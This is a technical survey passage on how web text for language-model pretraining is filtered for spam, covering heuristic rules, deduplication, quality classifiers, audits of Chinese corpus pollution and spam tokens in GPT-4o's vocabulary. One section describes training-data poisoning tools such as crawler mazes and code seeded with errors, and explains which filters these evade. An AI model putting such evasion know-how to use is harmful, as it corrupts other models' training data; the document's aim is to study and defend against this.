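Developers then apply simple rules to the text, many of which come from Gopher, a language model that DeepMind announced in 2021. One rule requires a page to contain at least two occurrences of words from a list of eight common English words, such as "the", "of" and "with". Keyword lists often contain none of these. Another rule drops a page if too many of its lines, paragraphs or short word sequences are duplicates. Others limit the ratio of symbols to words and the average word length. Long average word length was also a sign of spam in the 2004 crawl that Ntoulas and colleagues analysed.

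These rules are easy to meet. One "the" and one "of" are enough for the rule on common words, and a spammer can avoid repetition by varying the phrases. A spammer doesn't need to know the rules, because text written to persuade human readers usually meets them.

C4's rules delete single lines as well as whole pages. They remove lines that do not end in a punctuation mark, very short lines, and lines that mention JavaScript or a cookie policy. This can cut a spammer's signature, such as "best online casino bonus", out of a comment section while keeping the article above it. But Penedo and colleagues found that the punctuation rule alone removed about 30% of all tokens in their test, which they considered too much, so they left it out of FineWeb. C4 also drops any page with a curly bracket, a common symbol in computer code.

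Such rules harm technical writing most, because a page of equations, like a page of spam, has many symbols and short lines. Reflection's engineers selected web pages about mathematics, science and programming by other means, then checked how much of them the standard Gopher-style rules would have removed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives the result as between 80% and 88% of the text in each subject, or about 1.8 trillion tokens in total.

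### Removing copies

Deduplication works well against spammers who publish the same text many times. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found that one 61-word sentence of garbled promotional text about wedding designs appeared more than 60,000 times in C4. They also found that models trained on deduplicated text reproduced memorised passages about ten times less often.

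The simplest method computes a short code, or hash, from each page's text and keeps one page per code. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages, and this step left 97 billion. Most of the copies were probably not spam, since crawlers often fetch the same page again and many sites republish the same news stories.

Changing a single character defeats an exact match, so developers also look for near-copies. FineWeb uses a method called MinHash, which breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences. Let *s* be the number of sequences that two pages share, divided by the number of different sequences in the two pages together. The method computes 112 hash values for each page, in 14 groups of eight, and treats two pages as copies if all eight values match in any group. The chance of this is

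1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

If two 500-word doorway pages differ only in the name of a town, which appears ten times, each change of name alters five of the 496 sequences on a page. The pages then share 446 of 546 distinct sequences, so *s* is about 0.82 and the formula gives a 95% chance of a match. If a spammer's software instead replaces every tenth word with a synonym, half of each page's sequences stay the same, *s* falls to one third, and the chance of a match is only 0.2%. If a language model wrote each page afresh, the pages would share even fewer sequences.

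Deduplication can also raise the proportion of spam. Penedo and colleagues first removed copies across all 96 snapshots, working from the newest to the oldest and deleting anything they had already seen. This removed 90% of the text from one 2013 snapshot. The remaining 10% contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords than the deleted text, and a model trained on it performed worse than one trained on the deleted text. A likely reason is that good pages stay online and reappear in later snapshots, while many spam pages soon vanish and so look unique. FineWeb therefore removes copies only within each snapshot, so a page can enter the corpus once for every snapshot it appears in.

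Penedo and colleagues then used the poor text to design new rules. They compared the two versions of the 2013 snapshot on more than 50 statistics, tested 16 possible rules and kept three. FineWeb drops a page if

- no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation,
- at least 10% of its characters are in duplicated lines, or
- at least 67% of its lines are shorter than 30 characters.

Together the three rules removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average benchmark score by about 1%. Because the poor version contained many keyword lists, these rules are closer to a spam filter than most filtering rules are, but they still measure only the form of the text.

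### Classifiers trained on good examples

Li and colleagues built the corpus DCLM-Baseline by using a classifier to choose among the pages that pass the rules. The classifier uses fastText, a fast program that judges a document by its words and pairs of adjacent words. They trained it on about 400,000 documents. Half were good examples from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and answers written mostly by language models, and from popular posts on the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The other half were a random sample of web pages that had passed the rules. The corpus keeps the 10% of documents with the highest scores.

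This filter worked best of the seven approaches that Li and colleagues compared. It raised a 1.4-billion-parameter model's benchmark score from 27.5 to 30.2. Selecting the top 20% of pages by PageRank instead lowered the score to 26.1, so the links that spammers work to get are no advantage at this stage.

Nobody labelled any spam for the classifier, so it only learned how the good examples differ from ordinary web pages. An ideal classifier of this type gives a document *x* the score

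*s*(*x*) = *p*(good) / (*p*(good) + *p*(web))

where *p*(good) is how likely such a document is among the good examples and *p*(web) is how likely it is in the web sample. Suppose that lists of products make up 1% of the good examples and 4% of the web sample. They score 0.2. If friendly explanations of how loans work make up 0.3% of the good examples and 0.1% of the web sample, they score 0.75, even if a lender wrote them to attract customers. Many SEO articles are friendly explanations, and a chatbot can produce them in the style of the good examples.

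Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, tested what such classifiers select. They trained models on web text filtered with varying strictness, using several sets of good examples. Stricter filtering generally improved the models' answers to school science questions. Unexpectedly, with most sets, the models got better at predicting the text of the good examples at first, then worse as filtering became stricter. With the strictest filters, they were sometimes worse at this than models trained with no filter.

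This happens because the formula gives a page a higher score for being unlike the ordinary web as well as for being like the good examples. When Nait Saada and colleagues divided one set of good examples into ten parts by score, stricter filtering consistently helped models predict only the highest-scoring parts. The filter's benefit therefore comes largely from removing poor pages. That helps against crude spam, which is typical of those pages. But the researchers also conclude that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject, which a careful spammer can imitate.

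### Classifiers trained on a language model's ratings

Another approach is to ask a language model to rate pages. For FineWeb-Edu, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for their value in primary and middle school teaching. Rating the whole corpus this way would have cost too much, so they trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings and kept pages that scored at least 3. This left 1.3 trillion of FineWeb's 15 trillion tokens. In a test with models of 1.7 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multi-subject exam, and from 46% to 57% on a set of science questions.

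Product listings and casino pages should score badly on a scale of teaching value. The filter also reduced the share of text on business, finance, entertainment, travel and property, which all attract commercial spam. It removed honest writing on those subjects too. A simple lesson on compound interest could pass even if it exists only to surround a link to a lender, because the classifier rates only teaching value.

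The *Beam Model Technical Report* compares both classifiers with Reflection's own judgments of quality. One test used a small set of pages that people had picked to expose mistakes, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects. Given one good and one bad page, the DCLM classifier scored the good one higher about 65% of the time and the FineWeb-Edu classifier 52% of the time, which is close to chance. Reflection's own classifier did so 91% of the time, but it had the advantage of training on labels from a language model that Reflection had set up to apply its idea of quality. The difference was not only a matter of taste, since Reflection also found that training on text chosen by its classifier took less computing to reach the same result than training on DCLM's choices.

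### Separate thresholds for each topic

A single quality threshold can remove whole subjects, as FineWeb-Edu's treatment of travel and business suggests. *Organize the Web* (2025) introduced a tool that labels pages by topic and format, so that developers can control the mix of subjects as well as the quality. Dolma 3, the corpus behind the open model described in *Olmo 3* (2025), uses these labels. Graf and colleagues explain that a page has to score above a threshold set for its topic, so a recipe isn't held to the same threshold as a chemistry textbook.

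Setting a separate quality threshold for each topic protects good pages on commercial subjects, but it can also protect spam. Suppose a topic contains 100 pages, 80 of them promotional, and a developer keeps the best half. Even with a perfect ranking, 30 of the 50 pages kept would be promotional, because only 20 pages in the topic are not. A single threshold for the whole corpus could have removed all 80.

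Some developers also repeat their highest-scoring text in training. Reflection follows an approach from Olmo 3 in which pages with higher scores appear more often, up to about twice for its English web text. A spam page with a top score could then appear about twice.

### How much text survives

In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) measured the effect of several filters on a random sample of about 670 million tokens from Common Crawl. They applied the first three filters in the table separately, and the last two are combinations. RefinedWeb is an earlier web corpus whose rules include versions of the first three, and DCLM-Baseline adds deduplication and the fastText classifier to those rules.

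| Filter | What it requires | Share of tokens kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | A high score from a language classifier | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Few duplicated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | At least two common English words | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb rules | The three rules above and similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb rules, deduplication and classifier | 2.1% |

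These filters mostly remove text in other languages, not spam. The English filter keeps only 28.2% of the tokens, although English is the main language of about 45% of Common Crawl's text records. Much of that gap probably arises because many tokenizers were built largely on English text and split other languages into more tokens. The rule on common English words removes many of the same pages. If the first three filters worked independently, only 6.4% of the tokens would pass all three (0.282 × 0.453 × 0.504). But 13% pass these three and several more, so the filters must overlap heavily.

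DCLM-Baseline keeps only one token in 48, so its pipeline clearly removes legitimate pages as well as spam. In the 2004 sample, 13.8% of pages were spam. If spam made up the same share of tokens today and the pipeline removed all of it, spam would account for only about 14% of the discarded text, though the true share is unknown. Mohri and colleagues question whether such filtering helps at all when computing power is plentiful.

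### Three pages in the pipeline

Three invented pages show how the rules treat different kinds of spam. The first is a keyword-stuffed page with 40 lines, made up of 20 different lines that each appear twice, such as "cheap plumber Leeds emergency plumber Leeds".

The second is a fluent review of ten air fryers by someone who has never used one. It has 1,200 words in 40 paragraphs, ten product names as headings and ten affiliate links that read "Check latest price". The third is a good 1,500-word article on soil chemistry with one spam comment below it. The comment says "Thanks for the great info!" and is signed "best online casino bonus" on a separate line.

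| Rule | Keyword page | Affiliate review | Article with spam comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | None: fails | Passes | Passes |
| More than 12% of lines end in punctuation | 0%: fails | 67%: passes | 97%: passes |
| Less than 10% of characters in duplicated lines | 50%: fails | 2%: passes | 0%: passes |
| Less than 67% of lines under 30 characters | 0%: passes | 33%: passes | 6%: passes |

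The keyword page fails three of the four rules, and failing one is enough to remove it. The review passes all four because it is made of ordinary sentences. If its author did not copy it, deduplication won't remove it either. A strict classifier may still reject it. FineWeb-Edu's probably would, because the review has little educational value, but it would probably reject an honest review for the same reason.

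The article passes because the rules apply to the page as a whole. The comment makes up nine of about 1,500 words, or 0.6%, so it barely changes the average that a fastText score depends on. The comment is more likely to survive if the article is better. Only a filter that works on smaller pieces of the page could remove the comment and keep the rest. For example, C4's punctuation rule would delete the signature, and deduplication by paragraph could catch a comment that software had posted word for word on thousands of blogs.

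Evidence from real pages fits this pattern, although it concerns tools for sabotaging AI training, not commercial spam. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Nepenthes, a program that traps AI crawlers in an endless maze of meaningless pages. A reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline kept only 3.0% of the maze pages in Common Crawl's archive. The released FineWeb corpus contains at least one maze page, found in a search of two crawls that had captured 36. Another tool, Poison Fountain, publishes computer code that looks normal but often contains errors. A reconstruction of the filters for StarCoder2, a model for programming, kept 93.6% of this code. The two figures are not directly comparable because they come from different pipelines, but filters that check form are unlikely to find errors in well-formed text.

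### Finding useful text among low-rated pages

Filters discard so much honest text that some of it should be worth recovering. In *Unlocking Latent Value*, Varshney, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026) started with a private web corpus that three classifiers had sorted into 200 levels of quality. Developers usually train mostly on the top level. The researchers had a language model label 14 million pages by how long the information stays useful and how much it depends on a particular culture. They then trained smaller models to apply these labels, along with others such as depth of reasoning, to the rest of the corpus.

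Models trained on text that the best combination of labels selected from levels 191 to 199 beat models trained on the unfiltered top level by an average of 6.7% on reasoning tests and 13.7% on coding tests. Filtered text from lower levels, which many pipelines would throw away, also produced better coding results than the top level. The gains were smaller on tests of general knowledge. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a page is spam.

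The most valuable single property was whether a page's information stays useful for years. This property distinguishes a tutorial from yesterday's share prices, but it helps less against spam. Varshney and colleagues count how-to guides among the most durable pages, and content farms mass-produce these guides because people keep searching for them.

*TBDFILTERING* (Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that filters groups of similar pages instead of single pages. The program sorts pages into clusters by meaning, and a language model rates a sample from each cluster. The program keeps a cluster if nearly all of the sample is good and drops it if nearly all of the sample is bad. It splits mixed clusters into smaller ones and tries again. In tests on three web corpora, models trained on the selected text did better on average across eight benchmarks than models trained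 on a random selection.

This method could be efficient against spam that follows a template, because thousands of similar pages would fall into a few clusters and the program could remove them all after a handful of ratings. The air fryer review would be harder to catch, since it would probably land in a cluster with honest reviews. The program would have to keep splitting that cluster, and even rating the review on its own would help only if the language model could tell that the reviewer had never used an air fryer.

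## Audits of how much spam is left in training corpora

No filter removes all spam, so researchers have to inspect a corpus to find out how much is left. The most detailed audit covers Chinese, in which whole spam phrases can become single tokens that are easy to count. Direct counts for English are scarce, although most research on filtering uses English text.

### How the Chinese audit works

In 2026 Zhang and colleagues audited 11 open Chinese corpora and six yearly snapshots of Common Crawl. They estimate that counting all the tokens in one terabyte of text would take months. Their four-step method takes hours.

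1. A program reads the corpus from the beginning and stops when it has enough text.
2. Byte-pair encoding builds a vocabulary from this sample, and the program counts how often each token occurs. Any frequent phrase can become a token, so the researchers don't need to know the spam phrases in advance.
3. A language model reads each token together with search results for it. It then assigns the token to one of six categories: normal, adult content, online gambling, online gaming, online video or "anomalous", which means odd phrases and meaningless fragments.
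4. The program adds up the frequencies in each category. The "pollution" of a corpus is the share of all categories except "normal".

Zhang and colleagues tested the sampling by comparing small samples of Common Crawl with a full count. With a 0.25% sample, the category shares had a relative error of 4.25%, which would be less than one percentage point for a category with a 20% share. The sample contained 77% of the tokens in the full vocabulary, and the audit ran 148 times faster.

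Reading a corpus from the beginning is faster than taking a random sample, but a random sample is safer. In one comparison on Common Crawl, reading from the beginning took 77 seconds instead of 29 minutes and gave almost the same category shares. It might work less well on a corpus that its developers had sorted by source or quality.

The sampling error does not account for mistakes in the labels. The model that assigned them was trained on human labels from the group's 2025 study, and it matched 97.32% of the human labels held back for testing. Agreement fell by at most about one percentage point on results from another search engine or for another country.

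### Pollution in 11 corpora

The corpora range from mostly polluted to almost clean.

| Corpus | Main source and processing | Polluted | Largest polluted category |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSCAR | Common Crawl, lightly processed | 83.38% | Adult, 76.10% |
| mC4 | Common Crawl, with C4-style rules | 25.41% | Gambling, 23.17% |
| HPLT | Common Crawl and Internet Archive, filtered | 4.95% | Adult, 1.95% |
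| CulturaX | mC4 and OSCAR, cleaned further | 3.36% | Gambling, 2.45% |
| ChineseWebText | Common Crawl, with rules and quality scores | 2.35% | Anomalous, 1.73% |
| ROOTS (one part) | Curated multilingual collection | 2.02% | Anomalous, 1.79% |
| WanJuan | Web pages, books, patents and exams, cleaned | 0.75% | Anomalous, 0.33% |
| MAP-CC (web part) | Chinese part of Common Crawl | 0.69% | Anomalous, 0.38% |
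| SkyPile | Web pages, filtered and deduplicated | 0.61% | Anomalous, 0.42% |
| CCI3 | Trusted Chinese sites, filtered in two stages | 0.55% | Anomalous, 0.37% |
| WuDao | Chinese web pages, cleaned with rules | 0.50% | Anomalous, 0.31% |

OSCAR's makers intend it as raw material for developers to filter, so its figure does not mean that anyone trained a model on text that was 83% pornography. CulturaX's developers combined releases of mC4 and OSCAR, then filtered by web address, removed poor text and deduplicated the rest. This cut pollution to 3.36%, far below the level in either source.

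ChineseWebText allows a closer comparison because its developers scored each text for quality and also released a smaller version with only the texts that scored above 90. Pollution is 2.35% in the full version and 0.50% in the smaller one. Gambling terms fall from 0.22% to 0.02%, but adult terms stay at 0.05%.

### What the percentages measure

Zhang and colleagues counted only tokens with at least three Chinese characters, so these figures are not percentages of documents or of all text. Most Chinese words have one or two characters, so the longer tokens are mostly names, stock phrases and slogans. Spammers repeat slogans word for word, which makes their text especially likely to produce long tokens.

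Suppose a sample contains 1,000 tokens, of which 940 have one or two characters and 60 are longer. If 48 of the longer tokens come from pornographic sites, the audit's figure is 80%, although those 48 are only 4.8% of all the tokens. The true share of spam text would be higher than 4.8%, because pornographic pages also contain short tokens. Some of these are explicit, such as 毛片 ("pornographic film"), which the audit excludes because it has only two characters.

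As in the group's 2025 study, the categories also include text that isn't spam. "Watch online" and "video loading" both count as pollution under online video. The problem is worst in the cleaner corpora, where most or much of the pollution is "anomalous". The researchers audited a part of ROOTS labeled "uncorpus", which seems to consist of United Nations documents and presumably contains almost no spam. Its polluted tokens include "UN Web TV", "sex tourism", "Kenya and" and 性和透明度, which the paper translates as "sex and transparency". The first character can mean "sex", but it is also a suffix like the English "-ity", so the token is probably the end of a phrase such as "accountability and transparency".

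Most of the 2.02% for ROOTS is therefore probably false alarms, and the five corpora with lower figures could contain little real spam. WuDao's distinctive polluted tokens include "game loading" and a medical phrase about erectile dysfunction.

Zhang and colleagues did check how labelling errors affect their results for Common Crawl. They changed 2.68% of the labels, the model's error rate in the test, and recalculated the totals. The biggest change was 1.55 percentage points. Their results fit a simple formula. If *P* is the polluted share and *e* the error rate, and each wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other five categories, the total changes by

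*e*(1 − *P*) − *eP*/5

For the 2021 snapshot, where *P* was 35.35%, this gives 1.54 points, as the researchers found. For WuDao, where *P* is 0.50%, it gives 2.66 points, more than five times the measured pollution. Real errors in WuDao must be rarer than that, since false alarms can't exceed the 0.50% total. The ranking of the cleanest corpora still means very little, but the gap between them and OSCAR or mC4 is far too big for labelling errors to explain.

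### Six years of Chinese text in Common Crawl

From the raw crawl, Zhang and colleagues sampled 1% of the Chinese text in each year's February snapshot, or about ten gigabytes per snapshot.

| Year | All pollution | Adult | Gambling | Online video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 35.35% | 24.73% | 5.31% | 3.93% |
| 2022 | 61.87% | 54.53% | 1.05% | 4.75% |
| 2023 | 62.90% | 55.86% | 0.54% | 4.89% |
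| 2024 | 34.83% | 28.01% | 1.48% | 3.86% |
| 2025 | 38.01% | 30.53% | 0.74% | 5.05% |
| 2026 | 79.52% | 68.72% | 0.21% | 8.39% |

Pollution more than doubled between 2021 and 2026, but not steadily. It was only slightly higher in 2025 than in 2021, so the overall increase depends on the 2026 snapshot. With one crawl per year, researchers cannot tell how much of each jump comes from changes in the web and how much from which sites the crawler visited that month.

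Gambling terms became much rarer between the 2021 and 2026 snapshots. Their share of all terms fell partly because the share of adult terms grew, but they also declined relative to normal terms, from about 8 per 100 normal terms to about 1. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this decline fits with a Chinese crackdown on cross-border gambling.

A filter built for the spam of 2021 could therefore target the wrong kind of spam five years later. The crawl also leaves a lot of Chinese spam for filters to remove. In the 2026 snapshot, polluted long Chinese tokens outnumbered normal ones by almost four to one.

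### Why keyword lists go stale

Spam phrases differ between corpora and change over time, so a list of banned phrases is a limited remedy. Zhang and colleagues found 106,671 distinct polluted tokens across the 11 corpora. Of these, 96.4% occurred in only one corpus, and 252 occurred in at least eight. The shared ones include 老司机 ("old driver"), slang for someone who knows where to find pornography, and 威尼斯人 ("Venetian"), the name of a casino resort.

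The 96.4% figure exaggerates the problem. It counts distinct strings, however rare, and each corpus has its own tokenizer, which may split the same phrase differently. For example, 王者荣耀 (the game Honor of Kings) is one of the shared tokens, but ChineseWebText also has "n王者荣耀" as a separate token. The extra "n" is probably left over from the code for a line break. A filter that searched for the game's name would catch both versions.

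Changes over time are a more serious obstacle. Zhang and colleagues measured the overlap between consecutive years by dividing the number of tokens found in both years by the number found in either. Over the full vocabulary, the overlap averaged 0.48 for normal tokens, 0.20 for adult tokens and 0.15 for gambling tokens. If the two yearly lists are equally long, an overlap of *J* means that 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the first list reappears in the second, which is 65% for normal tokens but only 33% for adult tokens and 26% for gambling tokens.

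The losses are mostly brand names and titles. "Lecheng Sports" appeared and later disappeared, while 娱乐城 ("casino") persisted. The researchers think that blocked sites keep coming back under new names. A list of short, generic terms should therefore stay useful for longer than a list of brands, and the researchers published a dataset that could help to build such a list of generic terms. It groups 630,684 tokens, both normal and polluted, into 92,972 families, each organised around the shortest string its members share.

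Filtering on short strings can remove legitimate text. For example, 北京赛车 ("Beijing car racing") is a form of lottery betting, but a filter that blocked 赛车 ("car racing") would also delete news about motor sport.

### Two figures for pollution in mC4

The 2026 audit puts pollution in the Chinese part of mC4 at 25.41%, while Zhang and colleagues put it at between 2% and 3% in their 2025 study. The later paper does not explain the difference, but the two results are compatible.

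In the 2025 study, a direct count with each polluted token checked by hand gave 2.14%. The researchers also estimated each token's frequency from its position in the vocabulary, since byte-pair encoding merges frequent strings first. They fitted this relationship on four other corpora, applied it to mC4 and got 3.13%. The estimate is about 46% higher than the count, so the method is useful for little more than orders of magnitude.

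Both of these figures are shares of Chinese tokens, apparently of any length, and the researchers gave longer tokens more weight. The 2026 figure leaves out one-character and two-character tokens. If nearly all polluted tokens are long, and long tokens make up a share *L* of the Chinese text, then

share of all Chinese text = 25.41% × *L*

This equals 2.14% if *L* is about 8%, and 3.13% if *L* is about 12%. Either value of *L* is plausible for a language in which most words have one or two characters, but neither paper reports it. Differences in the samples and tokenizers may also have contributed. A larger vocabulary has room for more slogans, so the result depends on how many tokens the researchers choose to create.

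Neither figure measures how many documents in mC4 are spam. A share of 2% could mean that one page in 50 consists entirely of gambling phrases, or that most pages have a line of them at the bottom. Pages that are entirely spam are much easier to remove, but mC4 contains at least some ordinary pages with spam added, such as the 2019 news page that mentions a lottery 67 times.

### Spam labels in English corpora

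This method does not work for English, because the tokenizer splits phrases at the spaces. The 2026 team built vocabularies of 150,000 tokens from Common Crawl and found 76,404 polluted tokens in the Chinese one and only 413 in the English one. The English tokens were single words such as "casino" or pieces of web addresses, so the lower count doesn't mean the English web is cleaner. An English audit has to judge phrases, sentences or whole pages.

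The clearest figure for English comes from *Organize the Web*, which presents WebOrganizer, a tool for labelling web pages by topic and format. The developers of Dolma 3 used it to balance topics. One of its 24 formats is "Spam / Ads", which covers pages that consist mainly of spam, stuffed keywords or short advertisements, as well as pages with no apparent purpose. In a corpus of 200 billion tokens from Common Crawl, this format accounted for 2.2% of the text, or about 4.4 billion tokens.

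The 2.2% describes the spam that remained after rules and deduplication had cut the corpus down from 1.6 trillion tokens, not the spam in the raw crawl. Quality classifiers reduced it further.

| Format | Before quality classifier | After FineWeb-Edu's classifier | After DCLM's classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam / Ads | 2.2% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Product page | 11.5% | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Listicle | 3.1% | 2.8% | 3.1% |
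| User review | 1.9% | 0.2% | 1.2% |

DCLM's classifier is surprisingly weak at filtering out spam. In the project's training runs, the researchers kept about 29 billion of the 200 billion tokens, or 14.5%. If the shares in the table describe that selection, DCLM's classifier kept about 9% of the spam and FineWeb-Edu's kept about 3%. DCLM's was much stricter with ordinary product pages, keeping less than 4% of them, perhaps because some spam reads more like a helpful explanation than product pages do.

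The 2.2% could be too low or too high as an estimate of spam. Each page can have only one format, so an article with a spam comment counts as an article. A fake review of ten air fryers would probably count as a listicle, and neither classifier changes the share of listicles much. The label also covers harmless pages, such as short advertisements for real services.

A small classifier, trained to imitate Meta's much larger language model Llama 3.1 405B, assigned the labels. On pages to which the larger model assigned a format with high confidence, the two agreed 91.8% of the time overall and 80.5% for the format with the lowest agreement. Because the spam category is so small, mislabeling just 1% of other text as spam would account for almost half of the 2.2%.

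*Essential-Web v1.0* (Hojel, Pust and colleagues, 2025) labels each document in a far larger corpus with one of the same 24 formats. The corpus contains 23.6 billion English documents, or 24 trillion tokens, from 101 Common Crawl snapshots. The labels are public, so anyone can count or remove the documents marked as spam or advertising with a simple query. The researchers used the labels mainly to select good text on mathematics, programming, medicine and science.

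Their tests also show how far people disagree about such labels. They had six people label documents by subject, format, depth of reasoning and level of education, and measured agreement with a version of Cohen's kappa:

κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ)/(1 − *P*ₑ)

Here *P*ₒ is the share of documents on which two labellers agree, and *P*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Pairs of people scored between 0.38 and 0.54 on average across the four kinds of label, while two language models, Claude Sonnet 3.5 and DeepSeek-V3, scored 0.81 with each other. Each person also agreed more with the language models than with the other people.

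Language models therefore label documents consistently, but not necessarily accurately, since two models can make the same mistakes in identifying spam. The test results don't include a separate agreement figure for the spam label. Because people disagree so much, a hand count of English spam would need several judges for each document.

### Related evidence on English and other languages

Other audits of English text measure things that overlap with spam. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined where the text in C4, a corpus of 365 million documents and 156 billion tokens, came from and what the filters had removed. The website that contributed the most text was a collection of patents. More than a tenth of the patents came from offices that require a language other than English, and many of those were machine translations. A corpus can thus contain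 a lot of machine-made text that is unrelated to spam.

"Documenting Large Webtext Corpora" reports that C4's list of "bad words" removed 30 million documents and 42 billion tokens from a corpus that would otherwise have had 395 million documents and 198 billion tokens. In a sample of 100,000 removed documents, only 31% belonged to groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The removed documents averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for those that stayed, probably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word. Counting the documents that such a list removes would therefore greatly overestimate the amount of pornographic spam.

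*Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) cites a 2021 study by Luccioni and Viviano that found sexually explicit content on about 2% of Common Crawl's pages, using 1% of a crawl's files. This share of pages isn't comparable with the 24.73% for adult terms in the 2021 Chinese snapshot, which is a share of long tokens. It also isn't a measure of spam, because explicit pages may not be spam and most kinds of spam are not explicit.

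There is even less evidence on smaller languages. Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues audited multilingual web corpora in *Quality at a Glance* (2022), but Zhang and colleagues class this among the studies that assess broad properties such as document quality, which cannot reveal individual spam phrases. A document can also be useless for training without being spam, for example because it is in the wrong language. Spam could still be a bigger problem in a small language, because a single network of generated sites could contain more text than all the legitimate sites in that language.

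Auditors can also search an entire corpus. Altemir Marinas and colleagues indexed 1.5 terabytes of German, French, Italian and Swiss German text from FineWeb-2, a filtered multilingual corpus. The index can find both exact phrases and inexact matches, and most searches take milliseconds. An auditor could use it to count the pages that mention a particular casino, but would first need to know the casino's name.

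## Spam phrases in the vocabularies and outputs of deployed models

OpenAI does not release ChatGPT's training text, so outsiders cannot search it. But it does publish tokenizers, and their vocabularies contain clues about the text used to build them. The vocabulary of GPT-4o, which OpenAI reused in many later models, contains hundreds of phrases from gambling and pornography sites. In 2026 users began to report that newer OpenAI models were inserting such phrases into their output.

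### The discovery in May 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024 with a new vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens. The next day Tianle Cai, a PhD student at Princeton University, listed the 100 longest Chinese tokens in the vocabulary. According to MIT Technology Review's *GPT-4o's Chinese token-training data is polluted by spam and porn websites* (2024), only three were common enough to be used in everyday conversation, and the rest were gambling or pornography phrases. The longest meant "free Japanese porn video to watch". In the vocabulary of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the longest Chinese tokens were ordinary terms such as "life cycles".

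The phrases probably come from spam that promoters place on content farms and other people's websites. For example, Google had indexed a search-results page on a US National Institutes of Health site that contained the name of a Chinese porn site, and the same name appears in at least five of GPT-4o's tokens. Such pages often repeat whatever a visitor searched for, so a spammer can get a phrase onto a respected site without hacking it. The example shows how the phrases spread, but it does not show that OpenAI collected that page. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's questions.

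Deedy Das, an investor who once worked on Google Search, found no such problem among the longest Hindi and Bengali tokens and suggested that spammers rarely target those languages. An X user reported similar spam among the Korean tokens.

### Polluted tokens in nine vocabularies

For a 2025 study, Zhang and colleagues recruited labellers, who marked 773 (46.6%) of GPT-4o's long Chinese tokens, defined as those with at least three characters, as polluted. Of these, 459 related to gambling and 219 to adult content. The researchers classified tokens in most of the other vocabularies with a language model that they had trained on these labels.

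| Vocabulary | Polluted long tokens | Share of long Chinese tokens | Typical examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and later OpenAI models | 773 | 46.6% | Lottery and pornography slogans |
| BLOOM | 118 | 1.68% | Odd fragments |
| Qwen2 to Qwen3 | 48 | 1.00% | Online games, casinos |
| GLM-4 | 19 | 0.25% | Game names, recipe phrases |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17 | 0.17% | "Sex life", "play game" |
| Llama 3 | 6 | 5.77% | "Sun City casino", "watch online" |
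| MiniCPM | 6 | 5.77% | Gambling, online video |
| Gemma 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.08% | "Of game" |
| GPT-4 | 0 | 0% | None |

The gap between GPT-4o and the other models is even wider for spam tokens than for polluted tokens overall, because many of the other models' polluted tokens are not spam. For example, one of GLM-4's is an instruction to heat vegetable oil in a wok.

The count of 773 is more reliable than the percentage. The abstract of the paper's published version puts pornography and gambling at "more than 23%" of the long tokens, but the table's figures for those two categories add up to about 41%. The lower figure matches the share of all polluted tokens in a larger set of 3,920, which apparently includes two-character tokens. The number of long tokens is also unclear. If 773 is 46.6% of them, there are about 1,659, but a picture of the labelling tool shows 923.

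Zhang and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's score of zero may indicate clean training text. This is weak evidence, because GPT-4's vocabulary has few long Chinese tokens of any kind. Llama 3 took about 100,000 tokens from an OpenAI tokenizer, apparently GPT-4's, and added 28,000 more. By the table's figures, it still has only about 104 long Chinese tokens.

OpenAI kept the polluted vocabulary. Zhang and colleagues found it in GPT-5 in August 2025. According to the model card for *gpt-oss*, OpenAI's open models use GPT-4o's vocabulary with extra tokens for formatting conversations.

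### Why models mishandle these tokens

Zhang and colleagues asked ten OpenAI models to explain the meaning of a token and, in a separate task, to repeat the token exactly. DeepSeek-V3 judged the explanations. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models.

| Model | Explained normal tokens | Explained polluted tokens | Repeated normal tokens | Repeated polluted tokens |
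|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.1 | 72.2 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| GPT-4o | 88.0 | 43.7 | 96.0 | 54.2 |
| GPT-4.5 | 81.8 | 47.9 | 97.1 | 60.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.2 | 46.2 | 96.7 | 51.7 |
| o4-mini | 91.4 | 39.7 | 92.6 | 36.8 |

GPT-4-turbo is a useful comparison because its older vocabulary splits the same phrases into shorter tokens. It repeated every phrase correctly, but it explained spam phrases less well than normal ones, by about 14 percentage points, presumably because the names of gambling sites are obscure. The gap for GPT-4o was 44 points, so the tokens themselves probably account for roughly 30 of those points.

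A model can fail to repeat a phrase from its prompt because it does not receive the phrase as characters. The tokenizer replaces the phrase with a single number, and the model looks up the list of values for that token. The values start out random, and the model learns useful ones only if the token occurs often enough in training. Suppose a lottery slogan occurs 50,000 times in the text used to build the vocabulary and becomes a token. If the developer then filters out most spam and the slogan occurs only five times in the training text, the model learns almost nothing about it. Even if the model has learned useful values for each of the slogan's characters, it can't use them to read the slogan, because the tokenizer always merges the characters into one token.

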